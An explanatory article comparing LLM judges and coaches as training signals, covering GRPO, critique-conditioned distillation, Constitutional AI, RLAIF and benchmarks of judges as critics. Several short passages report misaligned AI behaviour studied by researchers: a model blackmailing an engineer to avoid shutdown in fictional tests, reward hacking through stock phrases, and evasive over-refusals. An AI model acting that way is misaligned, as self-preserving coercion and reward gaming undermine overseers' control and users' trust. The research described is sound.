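# LLM-as-a-Judge and LLM-as-a-Coach: Model Critiques as Evaluation and as Training Signal

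## What a judge model returns and what training can use

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having a large language model (LLM) assess text, usually an answer that another language model wrote. The assessment may be a score, a verdict that one answer is better than another, a written explanation, or a mixture. Developers use these assessments to compare and train models. LLM-as-a-coach is a newer term for using the written explanation, rather than the score, to train the other model. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two roles, and one of the prompts in its training data is a convenient example.

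Suppose a caterer asks a model to scale a recipe that yields 12 portions to feed 150 people. The correct factor is 150 ÷ 12, or 12.5, but the model multiplies every ingredient by 12, which makes only 144 portions. A second model gives the reply a score of 6 out of 10, with a paragraph explaining that the layout is clear and no ingredient is missing, but the factor should have been 12.5, so the food will be six portions short. The paragraph also advises dividing the number of guests by the recipe's yield before scaling any ingredient.

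If the second model serves as a judge, training uses its score of 6 and discards its written critique, whereas if it serves as a coach, training uses the critique and discards the score. The model in training, which researchers call the policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers), therefore learns from very different feedback in the two cases, even though the assessment is identical.

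A judge and a coach differ in which output the training procedure uses, and one model can fill both roles. Ye, Dong and colleagues gave their judge and coach nearly the same instructions, which were to check the answer against each criterion and then give a score from 1 to 10. They also told the coach to write general advice that would help with similar tasks, between two markers so that a program can extract it. A critique is a written assessment of an answer, and a critic is any model that writes one, regardless of how the text is used.

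### Measuring, rewarding, coaching

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who wanted a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and had judges compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade it against a reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues counted the judge's explanations as an advantage because people could read them. In their opening illustration, GPT-4 picks a winner and adds that the losing assistant should give clearer and more accurate examples. This advice is coaching, but an evaluation does not pass it back to the losing model.

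Judges are still commonly used to measure finished models in this way, where an error distorts a ranking but doesn't change the models. During training, the judge's score becomes a scalar reward, a single number for a whole answer, and the policy shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, including what its biases favor. A model can also read a critique and write a better answer while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Alternatively, a training method can use the critique to update the weights, so that later answers improve without one.

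Surveys of the field make similar distinctions but use the word "judge" more broadly. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) separates performance evaluation from "model enhancement", which includes rewards during training, choosing the best of several answers, and feedback for revision. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counts critics and reward models as judges, and a judge's output can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. By that definition, a coach is a kind of judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) makes a finer distinction that is more useful here. It divides what an assessment can contain into a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback, meaning suggestions for improvement. In the catering example, "the factor should have been 12.5" explains the 6, while "divide first" is feedback. A critique may explain a lot but include very little that a model could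 act on.

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one evaluator in different ways, which makes it easy to separate what a judge returns from what training uses. The evaluator reads the record of an agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as web search. It returns a reasoning trace, a critique and a score between 0 and 1. In the Reagent-C variant, the agent reads the critique and tries again with its weights frozen. Reagent-R leaves out the critique and adds 0.3 times the score to a reward for a correct final answer.

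Reagent-U combines the two. The agent makes a first attempt, reads the critique and makes a second. Both attempts then receive scores and go into one pool for the usual reinforcement learning update. The critique changes which answers the agent produces, but the training signal is still the scores, which determine which answers the update reinforces.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

How much a score leaves out depends on the task. A verifiable task is one whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that has to pass tests. When the only goal is a correct answer, a right-or-wrong score leaves out nothing about the outcome, and a program produces that score more reliably than an unaided judge. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference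 solution to the prompt reduced that to 3. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the reason to prefer a program wherever one can check the answer still holds.

Non-verifiable tasks have no answer key. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) gives creative writing, dialogue and ethical reasoning as examples, and notes that a judge cannot supply a useful training signal if it cannot recognise a good answer. The same applies to coaches, since a model that misses what is wrong with a poem will not write helpful advice about it.

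The usual way to make judging more orderly is to use a rubric, a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt, against which a model checks the answer. Ye, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write one for every training prompt. For the catering request, the rubric gave a weight of 5 to mathematical accuracy, 4 to clear instructions, 3 to including every ingredient and 2 to formatting, with a penalty of 2 for wrong scaling. A program could check only part of this task, since it could verify the factor of 12.5 but could hardly judge whether the steps are clear.

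A rubric splits quality into parts, and a scalar reward puts the parts back together. Suppose one simply added up the weights. The answer that multiplied by 12 loses the 5 points for accuracy and takes the penalty, which leaves 4 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 7. A second answer with the right factor and a neat layout, but muddled steps and no salt, earns 5 + 2, also 7. One cook needs to check the arithmetic and the other needs to reread the recipe, and a reward of 7 cannot tell them apart. (Ye, Dong and colleagues had their judge weigh the criteria as a whole instead of adding them up, but the result is still one integer.)

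### How GRPO learns from scores

A reward has to become a change in the policy's weights. The method that recurs throughout this literature is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on maths problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

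$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the policy from moving too far, training caps how much any one update gains from changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model.

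Suppose the judge scores four answers to the catering question 6, 8, 10 and 10, giving the 6 to the one that multiplied by 12. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66, so the advantages are roughly −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The update moves the policy away from the 6, slightly away from the 8, and equally towards both 10s. One of the 10s might round awkward quantities to measures a kitchen can use, while the other calls for 3.125 cups of flour. Even if the judge's explanation mentions this difference, the update doesn't use it.

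If all four answers had scored 10, every reward would have equaled the mean and the scores would have provided no training signal, however much the answers differed. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. With scores of 9, 10, 10 and 10, the mean is 9.75 and the standard deviation only 0.43, so the 9 receives an advantage of −1.7. GRPO therefore penalizes this near-perfect answer more than it did the 6 in the first group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers barely vary. It also discusses a proposal to leave out the division. Doing so would give less weight to hard questions that the policy rarely gets right, which may be valuable to learn from.

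GRPO in its basic form also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. The answer that multiplied by 12 had a clear layout and a complete list of ingredients, and the update discourages those along with the wrong number. This misplaced penalty averages out only over many samples, as good layouts also appear in high-scoring answers. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores each step of the reasoning, so that a token's advantage depends on the scores of the steps that end at or after it. This narrows down where an answer went wrong, but a low score for the step containing "12" doesn't show that the number should have been 12.5.

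### How distillation learns from text

The formula above requires a number, so it can't take a written critique directly. The main way to train a model on a critique is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it, token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares the training options to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing many games and hearing only who won. Training on the teacher's own texts is like watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like playing your own game while a stronger player rates every move.

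The rating usually comes from the reverse KL divergence, the default objective according to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). At each position in the student's answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token $v$. Writing $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, the divergence at that position is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \, \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

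and training lowers its average over the whole answer. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. "Reverse" refers to the weighting: the sum weights each token by the student's probability and not the teacher's.

Suppose the student has written "multiply each ingredient by" and only two tokens can follow, "12" and "12.5". The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), which is 1.66 − 0.30, or about 1.36. If the student moved to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would fall to 0.51. Unlike the score of 6, this signal applies to one place in the answer and includes a replacement, the teacher's preferred "12.5".

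Implementations differ in how much of the sum they compute. Thinking Machines Lab looks only at the token the student wrote and sets the reward to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that this reward is positive when the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does, and negative otherwise. Here "12" would get −2.1 and "12.5" would get +1.5. If the student writes "12", it learns that this token was a poor choice, but it has to sample "12.5" to learn that it is better. Other implementations compare many candidate tokens at each position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16, since a full comparison would need the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary.

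Because of this weighting, a token that the student almost never writes adds almost nothing to the sum, so training does little to raise its probability even when the teacher strongly favours it. A student that already writes "12.5" one time in five will quickly learn to write it more often, but one that never writes it may not learn it this way at all. Thinking Machines Lab therefore treats reverse KL as a way to choose among behaviours a model already has some tendency to show, and relies on ordinary training on example texts to introduce new ones.

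In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is useful because it is a stronger model than the student. Figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, suggest that this can work well. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a student model scored 67.6% after reinforcement learning that took 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% after on-policy distillation that took 1,800 GPU hours. This comparison does not isolate the value of a signal for every token, because the distilled student also learned from a stronger model. Fu, Huang and colleagues find on-policy distillation or similar methods in public reports on several other recent models.

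A feedback-conditioned teacher removes that advantage. The teacher can be a copy of the student, and what it knows in addition comes from text in its prompt. *Flux-OPD* (2026) writes the two versions side by side, and the only change is that the teacher's probabilities now depend on an extra context $c$. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same Microsoft Research group, spell out the procedure. The student answers the prompt without seeing $c$. The teacher then receives $c$, the prompt and the student's finished answer, and computes its probabilities at each position of that answer without writing anything itself. The loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the average divergence per token:

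$$\text{loss}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{c}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $p_t$ stands for the student's probabilities at token $t$, given $x$ and the answer so far. The teacher's probabilities at the same point, $q_t^{c}$, also depend on $c$.

In the catering example, a teacher that is an exact copy of the student and has no critique in its prompt would also put 0.8 on "12". The divergence would be zero at every position, and the student would learn nothing. Adding the critique, which corrects the factor to 12.5, would shift the teacher to something like 0.1 on "12" and 0.9 on "12.5". Its probabilities for the headings and the list of ingredients should hardly move. The critique therefore gives the student a target for every token in the answer, though most of those targets barely change the student. After enough such updates,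 the student should favour "12.5" with no critique in its own prompt.

An experiment by Ye, Dong and colleagues provides evidence that text can pass into weights this way. They used notes that a small Qwen3 model had drawn from its own earlier attempts at Frozen Lake, a text game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The model succeeded 6.3% of the time on its own, 31.4% with the notes in its prompt, and 38.3% after distillation, with no notes in its prompt. Those notes had done best in a trial on separate games. Distillation from randomly picked notes gave 26.5%, so a good part of the gain depended on the quality of the text.

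The method also trains the student on the teacher's interpretation of the critique, right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour the teacher considers likely. This rules out one way of gaming a reward, but the teacher can still be wrong about the task. If the critique had given a factor of 12, or if the copy had misread it, the student would have been trained just as precisely toward the wrong number.

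### Other uses of the word "coach"

Li, Ren and Yan (2026) use "coach" in a different sense in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*. They train teams of agents that pass work to one another, and say they prefer "coach" to "judge" because their evaluator considers each action in context instead of checking final outputs against a fixed rubric. If one agent cannot find a file that an earlier agent should have saved, the evaluator marks down the earlier one. But the training algorithm receives only a scalar reward for each action, a score from 0 to 10, so the evaluator is a judge by the distinction drawn above.

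The same goes for *Agent-as-a-Coach*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. It addresses a weakness of judges in long training runs. Each evaluation is a fresh call to a model with no memory of its earlier scores, so nothing corrects a gradual drift in its standards. The proposed coach has memory and tools. It can look up its scoring history, detect that it has been favouring one type of task, and write itself notes for later evaluations. This may well improve the scores, but the coach still returns only scores, and the policy learns from them as it would from any other judge's.

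In *Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent*, by contrast, the coach is a second agent that steps in during the task, and only when the first agent's uncertainty is high.

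## Constitutional AI: critiques for rewriting, comparisons for reward

Developers used model feedback both to coach and to judge before either term was common. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm.

The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human labels. It had also made Anthropic's previous assistant evasive, because crowdworkers rewarded stock refusals to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues kept the human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and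 had a model apply it. The model first critiqued and rewrote answers, which were used as training examples. It then compared pairs of answers to produce a reward.

### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The critique stage began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, they instructed it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hacking, citing the neighbour's privacy and the legal risk.

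A revised answer can go through the same steps again. The researchers ran four rounds per prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then went back to a pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the prompts paired with the revised answers from all four rounds. They also mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model so that the new model would stay useful.

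The training examples contain neither the original answer nor the critique, so the critique affects the final model only through what it changes in the revision. The revision can include some of the critique's reasoning. In the wifi example, it gives the objections about privacy and the law as reasons for refusing. But any point left out of the revision is lost in training, and the examples don't show which part of the original answer was wrong. A feedback-conditioned teacher, by contrast, assesses every token of the student's own answer.

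### Whether the critique helped

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions directly, without a critique. They tested models of several sizes and scored the revisions with a preference model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Small models' revisions scored as more harmless when the models wrote a critique first. For large models, the two methods scored about the same, with critiques slightly ahead. One plausible explanation is that a large model can already tell what to remove when asked to remove harmful content, while a small one benefits from spelling it out. All the fine-tuning used revisions with critiques, so it's unclear whether the trained assistant would have been worse without the critiques.

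The critiques were often wrong, even from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and by the second revision the model answers that stealing is unethical and illegal. In its third critique, the model still faults the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal. In its fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children, and it drops the point about the law from the final revision. The first revision had already removed the harmful advice, so these mistakes did little damage here, but they changed the text that a model would be trained to imitate.

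The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made minor improvements. Harmlessness scores kept rising over the four revisions, while helpfulness scores fell.

Later tests on small open models found failures in both the critique and the revision. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), critiques by Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed harmful content, which left the revision with nothing to fix. Llama-3.1's critiques often identified the problem, but its revisions then added warnings around the harmful content instead of refusing. A good critique is therefore not enough if the model can't use it to write a better answer.

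### Comparisons, preference model and reward

For the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then received the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). In the basic version, it gave each option a probability without writing an explanation. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, became the label. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for (A) and 0.1 for (B) would become 0.75 and 0.25.

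These labels trained a preference model, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. A preference model gives each answer a score $s$, and the gap between two scores implies a probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Training brings this probability close to the label. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then uses the score of each new answer as its reward, as in RLHF.

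In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which made large models considerably better at picking the right answer on 438 test comparisons. The label still recorded only the choice. After reasoning, the model also gave its chosen option nearly all the probability, and training on such confident labels led to more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 would correspond to a gap of 4.6 between the preference model's scores for the two answers, while 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. The preference model could learn from these labels which answer the feedback model chose, but little about how strong that preference was and nothing about the reasons for it.

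### What each stage added

Crowdworkers compared the models in conversation, and Bai and colleagues converted their choices into Elo scores, ratings of the kind used in chess. After the critique stage, the assistant was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was more harmless but less helpful than a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, and it was less helpful and less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both qualities.

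The comparison stage made the assistant significantly more harmless than all of these, without making it much less helpful. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, the assistant became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. With too much training, the assistant added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", an early example of reward hacking.

The larger gain from comparisons is weaker evidence for judging over coaching than it appears. Every run of the comparison stage started from the model that the critique stage had produced, so the results don't show what comparisons would have achieved alone. Bai and colleagues saw the critique stage mainly as a way to shift the model towards better answers, so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration. The comparison with human labels was also uneven, because the crowdworkers evaluating the models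 were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas the human labels came from a period when evasive answers earned approval.

### When people write the feedback

Bai and colleagues described earlier work on human feedback as very similar to their critique stage. A few months later, the group behind that work followed it up on a larger scale in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), using summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote a summary, and a paid annotator described its most important shortcoming, usually in a sentence or two. The model then wrote five refinements. The researchers asked the same model, using five different wordings, whether each refinement incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest average probability of "yes". They fine-tuned the original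 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on up to 5,000 of these refinements.

For a post $c$ and its selected refinement $x_1^*$, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the refinement. Neither the first summary nor the feedback appears in it. As in Constitutional AI, training imitates a better answer and discards the text that led to it.

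Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model fine-tuned on refinements to summaries written by people 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the model's unrefined first attempts gave 27.3%. These differences are small, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points. The result is still surprising because evaluators clearly rated the human summaries above the refinements. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that a model can approximate refinements more easily because they are closer to what models already write.

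They also trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64. A separate evaluation put the methods side by side:

| Method, with 5,000 training examples | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refinements, then best of 64 | 50.8% |
| Best of 64 from the instruction-following GPT-3 | 45.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 35.4% |
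| Fine-tuning on feedback and refinements together | 26.1% |

Comparisons beat written feedback here, but they had the advantage of 64 attempts at every answer. Combining the two did best, which suggests that they taught the system partly different things. Only the method in the last row kept the feedback in the training text. The model learned to write feedback on a given summary and then a refinement, and it did much worse. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the double task was too hard for the model, or that they needed more data or better settings.

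Evaluators preferred the refinement over the first summary 59.4% of the time when the model was only told to improve the summary. Human feedback raised this by 4.5 points to 63.9%, and having the model select the best of five refinements added another 5.2 points, bringing it to 69.1%. These results fit the finding by Bai and colleagues that a large model can do much of the revision without a critique. Feedback had a clearer effect on whether the refinement fixed the summary's main shortcoming, which happened 30.8% of the time without feedback and 49.6% with it.

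Smaller models could hardly use the feedback. When asked to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest only 8.2%. Small models did benefit from critiques in Constitutional AI, but the task was very different, and Anthropic's models had already been trained to follow instructions. Removing only certain words requires a precise edit, while a harmful answer can be made harmless in many ways.

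Written feedback was also slow to collect. Annotators spent about 183 seconds on a piece of feedback, 62 on a comparison and 196 on writing an ideal summary. People asked to write feedback could therefore write the answer themselves in about the same time. Having a model write its own critiques saves most of this time, but people no longer check whether the critiques are right.

### What became of comparisons

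Bai and colleagues had changed both the source of the labels and the model that reinforcement learning started from, so it remained unclear how AI labels compared with human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* by training otherwise identical systems with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF). On summaries, evaluators preferred the RLAIF model to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, and the RLHF model to the same baseline 73% of the time. When they compared the two models directly, they preferred each half the time. In conversations about harmful topics, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

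They also did away with the preference model. It learns from answers that the policy wrote early on, and becomes less reliable as the policy changes. In their direct version, a judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability $P(i)$ that the judge gives to each:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i).$$

A judge that split its probability evenly between 7 and 8 would thus give 7.5, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. On summaries, evaluators preferred this version 60% of the time to one that used a preference model trained on labels from a judge of the same size. The judge's scores already served directly as the reward, as modern judges' scores do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces today's rubric-based rewards for tasks without an answer key back to these AI preference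 labels.

### What became of revised answers

Fine-tuning on revisions has changed less. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a model critiques an answer against a principle, giving a rationale and a separate list of required changes, and then rewrites the answer. A Mistral model trains on only the prompt and the rewrite, so the rationale and the list are still discarded.

Anthropic continues to use both kinds of feedback. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a longer constitution that explains its reasons. Anthropic said that Claude uses this document to write answers in line with its values and to rank possible answers, and that both the answers and the rankings can be used to train later models. Paid workers also still choose between answers, among other tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5.

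In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence for rewriting. They wanted Claude to stop taking unethical shortcuts in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In their best training data, users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted an answer, then reviewed the conversation with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt and rewrote the answer. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

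Another of their experiments suggests that keeping the reasons in the answer matters. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with extra instructions about ethics in the prompt, and deleted those instructions before training. In the new examples the assistant more often explained its values as well as making the right choice, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Scheurer and colleagues got worse results when they kept the feedback in the training text, but their model had to learn to criticise a flawed draft before improving it, whereas Claude's reasons were part of the good answer.

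## The same judge models tested as scorers and as critics

In Constitutional AI, models both critiqued answers and compared them, but the experiments don't show whether a model that does one well also does the other well. This matters to developers who need a critic, because they can look up how accurately most judge models pick the better of two answers, but seldom how useful their critiques are. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills in the same models.

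The JETTS benchmark pairs ten judge models with eight generators, the models that write the answers. The judges have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all weights stay fixed. In two of the three tasks, the judge only scores answers, and in the third it writes critiques for the generator to use. The best judges were useful scorers, but no judge's critiques beat methods that use less compute on average.

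### Reranking and beam search

In the reranking task, the generator writes ten answers to a prompt about maths, coding or following instructions. One answer comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and the other nine come from random sampling. The judge picks the best answer, either by comparing all 45 pairs or by rating each answer from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues measure the result as normalized helpfulness:

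$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the average performance of the answers the judge picks, $p_{\text{greedy}}$ is the average performance of the greedy answers, and $p_{\text{oracle}}$ is what a perfect judge would achieve with the same ten answers. Suppose the greedy answers solve 60 of 100 maths problems, and at least one of the ten answers is correct for 80 of them. A judge whose picks solve 65 problems has a helpfulness of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. If its picks solve only 58, its helpfulness is −0.1, and using the greedy answers without the judge would be better.

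SFR-Judge 70B, which Salesforce trained from a Llama model, scored 0.171, or about a sixth of the possible gain. The best judge scored 0.177. The best of three ordinary reward models, which return only a number, scored 0.113, and picking at random scored −0.193. But on two of the maths datasets, no judge reliably did better than taking the most common of the ten final answers.

In step-level beam search, the generator proposes ten versions of the next line of a solution, the judge keeps five, and the generator continues each in two ways. SFR-Judge 70B scored 0.138 on this task, while a reward model a tenth of its size, trained to rate single steps of mathematical reasoning, scored 0.195. Judges that did well at reranking also tended to do well here.

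### Refinement

In the critique task, the judge rates the generator's greedy answer and explains its rating. The generator reads both, then either rewrites the answer or replies that no revision is needed. This can repeat for up to nine rounds, giving at most ten answers, as in reranking. The judge then chooses one of them as the final answer. Only six of the judges could both rate a single answer and write a critique, and four of the generators took part.

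Refinement has no natural upper limit, because a good critique could in principle lead to an answer better than any of the samples. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a different measure, the effective improvement ratio:

$$\delta^{\text{Eff}} = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{greedy}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{reranked}}}\right).$$

A ratio above 1.0 means refinement did better than both greedy decoding and the same judge's reranking. Suppose critiques from the judge with a helpfulness of 0.25 lead to 63 solved problems. The ratio is 63/60 = 1.05 against greedy decoding and 63/65 = 0.97 against reranking, so the effective ratio is 0.97. The critiques improved on the greedy answers, but letting the judge choose among ten samples would have solved more problems.

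SFR-Judge 70B scored 0.951, and no judge's average exceeded 1.0. The last column of this table averages the first of the two ratios over all 32 combinations of dataset and generator:

| Judge | Reranking (0 = greedy) | Refinement (1 = no gain) | Refined answers relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 | 1.03 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 | 0.99 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 | 0.99 |
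| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 | 0.99 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 | 1.00 |

On the official measure, the worst scorers appear to be the best critics. This is largely because a good scorer's critiques have to produce better answers than its own reranking does. If the judge with a helpfulness of −0.1 wrote critiques that led to 60 solved problems, its effective ratio would be 1.0, higher than the 0.97 of the judge whose critiques led to 63. The same thing happened in the real data. When SFR-Judge 70B critiqued the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers to hard maths problems, the refined answers did 21% better than greedy decoding but 19% worse than the answers the judge picked by reranking.

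The best scorer was also the best at refinement, but it improved on greedy decoding alone by only about 3%. Even this gain may not be due to its critiques, since the same judge also chose the final answer from the revisions. However, Zhou and colleagues found that this choice usually made only a small difference.

### Why the critiques helped so little

Most generators rarely revised their answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama revised far more than the other three, but the judges still picked its original answer more often than any single revision. The revisions also stayed close to the first draft, and the best of them was usually worse than the best of ten independent samples.

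Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 refinements and found two main problems with the critiques. Judges gave high ratings to answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow, so the critiques gave the generator nothing to fix. The judges also criticized the style of fully correct answers, and the resulting rewrites sometimes made those answers wrong.

The format of the test probably contributed. In the reranking task, judges were much too lenient when they rated answers one at a time, and some gave all ten the same high score. They did better when they compared pairs, and most of the reranking scores in the table come from pairs. But the critiques explained ratings of single answers, so JETTS tested critiquing in the format where the judges did worse.

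The finding that critiques were ineffective applies to models from 2024. The judges that wrote the critiques were Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned to assess answers rather than to help improve them, and the generators in this task were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Later tests with newer models have been more favourable.

### Self-correction without outside information

The JETTS result resembles an older objection to critiques, that a model cannot correct its own reasoning without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about a point on those problems, but on multiple-choice common-sense questions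 it fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two rounds.

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Under that rule, GPT-4 improved from 95.5% to 97.5% on the same maths problems. In another study, the feedback prompt described a writing task more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

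They concluded that the models failed mainly as judges. GPT-3.5 could not tell which of its maths answers were right, so it changed more correct answers to incorrect ones than the other way round. This suggests that a critic must be able to judge answers with some accuracy, or its advice will do harm whenever the first answer was good.

Later results are mixed. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RealCritic* that self-critique still lowered the average accuracy of five out of six models on eight reasoning datasets. GPT-4o fell from 58.6% to 54.1%. Only OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved, from 59.3% to 62.6%. But its first answers had scored only 20.1% on college maths, where the other models scored 40% to 46%, so something other than the maths may have caused its low score. Self-critique more than doubled that score but lowered its scores on two science tests by more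 than 20 points.

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of progress. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 56.8% of 4,181 competition maths problems in one attempt. When three copies of the model discussed each problem and had to agree on an answer before submitting it, their first submissions were right 78.6% of the time. The copies had no outside information before their first submission, so a model's review of its own work can now help a great deal on hard problems.

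However, the discussion used an average of about 616,000 tokens per problem, including later retries, compared with 18,000 for a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had found that a debate between copies of a model did worse than a majority vote over the same number of answers, 83.0% against 88.2%. Yang and colleagues did not compare methods using equal amounts of computation, so their result doesn't show that discussion is the best use of it.

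### Right verdicts with useless explanations

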